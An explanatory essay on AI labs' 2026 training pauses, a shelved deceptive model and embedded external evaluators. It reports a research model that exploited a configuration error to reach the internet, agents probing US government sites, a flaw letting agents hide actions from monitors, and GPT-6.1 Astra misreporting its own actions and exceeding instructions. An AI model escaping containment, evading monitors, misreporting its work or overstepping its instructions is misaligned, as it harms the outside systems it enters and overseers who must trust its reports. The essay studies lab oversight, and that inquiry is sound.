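Almost immediately after the July break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores for what it does.

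On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week pause, which had already ended. Smaller training runs and tests continued. The largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September.

It is hard to say what rule OpenAI was following. In its Preparedness Framework, it had promised a halt at the Critical level until it had worked out suitable safeguards. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. The disclosure was admirably quick, but by 18 August some Astra training was running under stricter security while much of it was still paused. OpenAI formally placed the model at Critical only on 1 September,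 by which time it had safeguards to announce. One can read this as keeping the promise, or equally conclude that the promise never quite applied, because the model officially reached the threshold only once OpenAI was ready for it.

OpenAI presented the pause as its own choice, made to give itself time to meet its standards, and did not say who had ordered it. Under its rules, the chief executive would decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee could demand a longer delay. *An update on our safety & security practices*, which OpenAI published in 2024, describes the committee as independent and led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist. The committee may have been active all summer, but OpenAI did not mention it in either of its long posts about the incident and the pause.

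The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI had announced its tighter security about a month earlier. The pause began around 20 September, counting back from ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public heard of it on the 25th, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites over the summer.

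The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". So OpenAI set the condition and would also judge whether it had met it. Asked about AI around the same time, President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

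To test its repairs, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out again. They found ways out through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October. The company announced this on 23 October, so for three weeks people who had read about the pause would have assumed it was still on unless they had heard otherwise.

METR and Redwood had reported the day before on a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). No American agency licenses training runs, so OpenAI did not need government approval either.

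On 31 August, Anthropic said that it had also halted external cybersecurity evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In February it had dropped its old pledge to pause, so it had no promise to keep when it stopped this work. This suggests that the pledge mattered less than its critics and admirers believed, at least for short interruptions.

### The model that didn't meet the bar

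On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its instructions without asking.

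This is the year's best evidence of restraint. The model was nearly ready, OpenAI had a commercial reason to ship it, the timing was embarrassing, and as far as anyone knows the model hadn't hurt anybody.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". But the Preparedness Framework has no threshold for honesty to users or for staying within instructions, so the decision rested on a standard that outsiders could not look up. If another executive had decided that the model did meet the bar, outsiders could not have shown that OpenAI had broken its own policy.

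The decision also affected only one product. OpenAI had added two models to the GPT-6 family the week before, and a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain said the bar was extremely high for models OpenAI ships to users. But the trouble in July came mostly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a strict pre-release test would not have stopped it.

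### Eleven hundred signatures

Employees had been objecting since at least May 2024, when Jan Leike, who led a team at OpenAI working on how to control very capable AI, resigned and complained publicly that safety had come second to new products. The following month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism, to let staff report dangers anonymously to directors and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other methods had failed.

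That was close to Beck's proposal for engineers, and California's law and Anthropic's policy have since granted part of what they asked.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier" had more than 1,100 signatures from employees when it appeared in July 2026. The 2024 letter had thirteen, a striking difference even allowing for the industry's growth. The subject also changed. The 2024 letter called for the right to speak about dangers, whereas the title of the new one concerns the speed of development, which executives normally regard as theirs to decide.

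Signing with a thousand colleagues is fairly safe, since no company can easily dismiss them all. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left in September before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant it, though it doesn't show that he is right. The trouble with resigning in protest is that it also leaves the company with one fewer internal critic.

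Some insiders seem to have talked to reporters instead. Satter and colleagues relied on unnamed people familiar with the investigation for their account of how late OpenAI noticed the July attack. A spokeswoman complained of several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were. A month later OpenAI published dates that supported the main point.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", a title much like that of the employees' letter. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate across borders. Altman agreed the same day. The letter and the break-in may each have made it easier for the two of them to say this, but nobody can separate the effects. Amodei immediately committed his company only to the evaluators, the part of his plan that a single lab can carry out without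 losing ground to the others.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outside experts used to test models mainly shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the July incident, which arose much earlier in a model's development. Many of the dangers also depend on a company's habits, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model and how people respond to alarms. An outsider has to be present to observe these habits. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it wanted the work and later got some from OpenAI, but the events of May and July bear the argument out.

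Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR from publishing its findings. It can ask for cuts only in narrow categories, such as customers' data and details of a model's architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it cut and whether it thinks the cut was justified.

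These are much better terms than METR had for its GPT-5 report, which OpenAI's lawyers had to approve. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom banking regulators station in large banks. This makes it sound a little stronger than it is, because a bank cannot dismiss its inspectors and their regulator can order the bank to change what it does, while METR can only write a report.

Other evaluators are less independent. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's permission to publish its reviews. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with which it has run a joint business group under a December 2025 agreement. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture directly for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in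 which a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the lab. This seems right, given the Enron scandal, in which the company's auditor also sold it consulting.

When OpenAI signed its agreements with four outside groups on 16 November, it presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz reads this omission as a retreat. A pilot scheme may well grow into the full version. If it doesn't, no one can hold Altman to his pledge, since he made it to the public at large.

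The evaluators partly answer Beck's worry that outsiders lack the knowledge to recognise a hazard in time. They know the field, they can see inside the companies, and at least at Anthropic they are allowed to say what they find. But the companies invited them in, and none of the announced terms give them the power to stop a training run.

### Restraint that worked?

A defender of the labs could make a good case from this record. OpenAI interrupted its own work twice, gave a good deal of its computing power to monitoring, shelved a model it wanted to sell and published an embarrassing account of its failures. Anthropic suspended work though no rule required it to. Nobody died, and governments could hardly have acted as fast. The American president had said he didn't want to.

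It is doubtful, though, that the restraint worked. The first pause was meant to fix the security of OpenAI's research systems, but within weeks another model had got out onto the internet. OpenAI says it contained that model itself, whereas in July its own alert came days after Hugging Face had contained the attack, so the company was learning. But every stop came after an incident or a bad test result, and one pause in training lasted two weeks and the other 11 days. The biologists who halted gene splicing in 1974 did so before any accident had happened, and waited more than half a year for a meeting to decide what came next.

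On the other reading, these were public decisions made by private people, and the record makes this less open to dispute. A few executives decided how long to stop, what counted as fixed and when to start again. People outside the labs, including those whose systems the agents had entered, had no say in these decisions. The labs can reply that no legislature had asked for a say, which is nearly true of Washington. The reply is weaker for Australia, because its parliament had never heard of the tests and so could hardly have asked for a say in them.

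The two readings are compatible, because a company can use power well that nobody gave it. The difference between them matters when the lab restarts. Most people would support a lab that stops after an accident, and the labs' critics had been asking for exactly that. Restarting exposes outsiders to the danger again, and because waiting hurts the company, this is when it has the least reason to consult anyone. OpenAI publicly disclosed its September pause within five days, but took 22 days to mention that the pause had ended.
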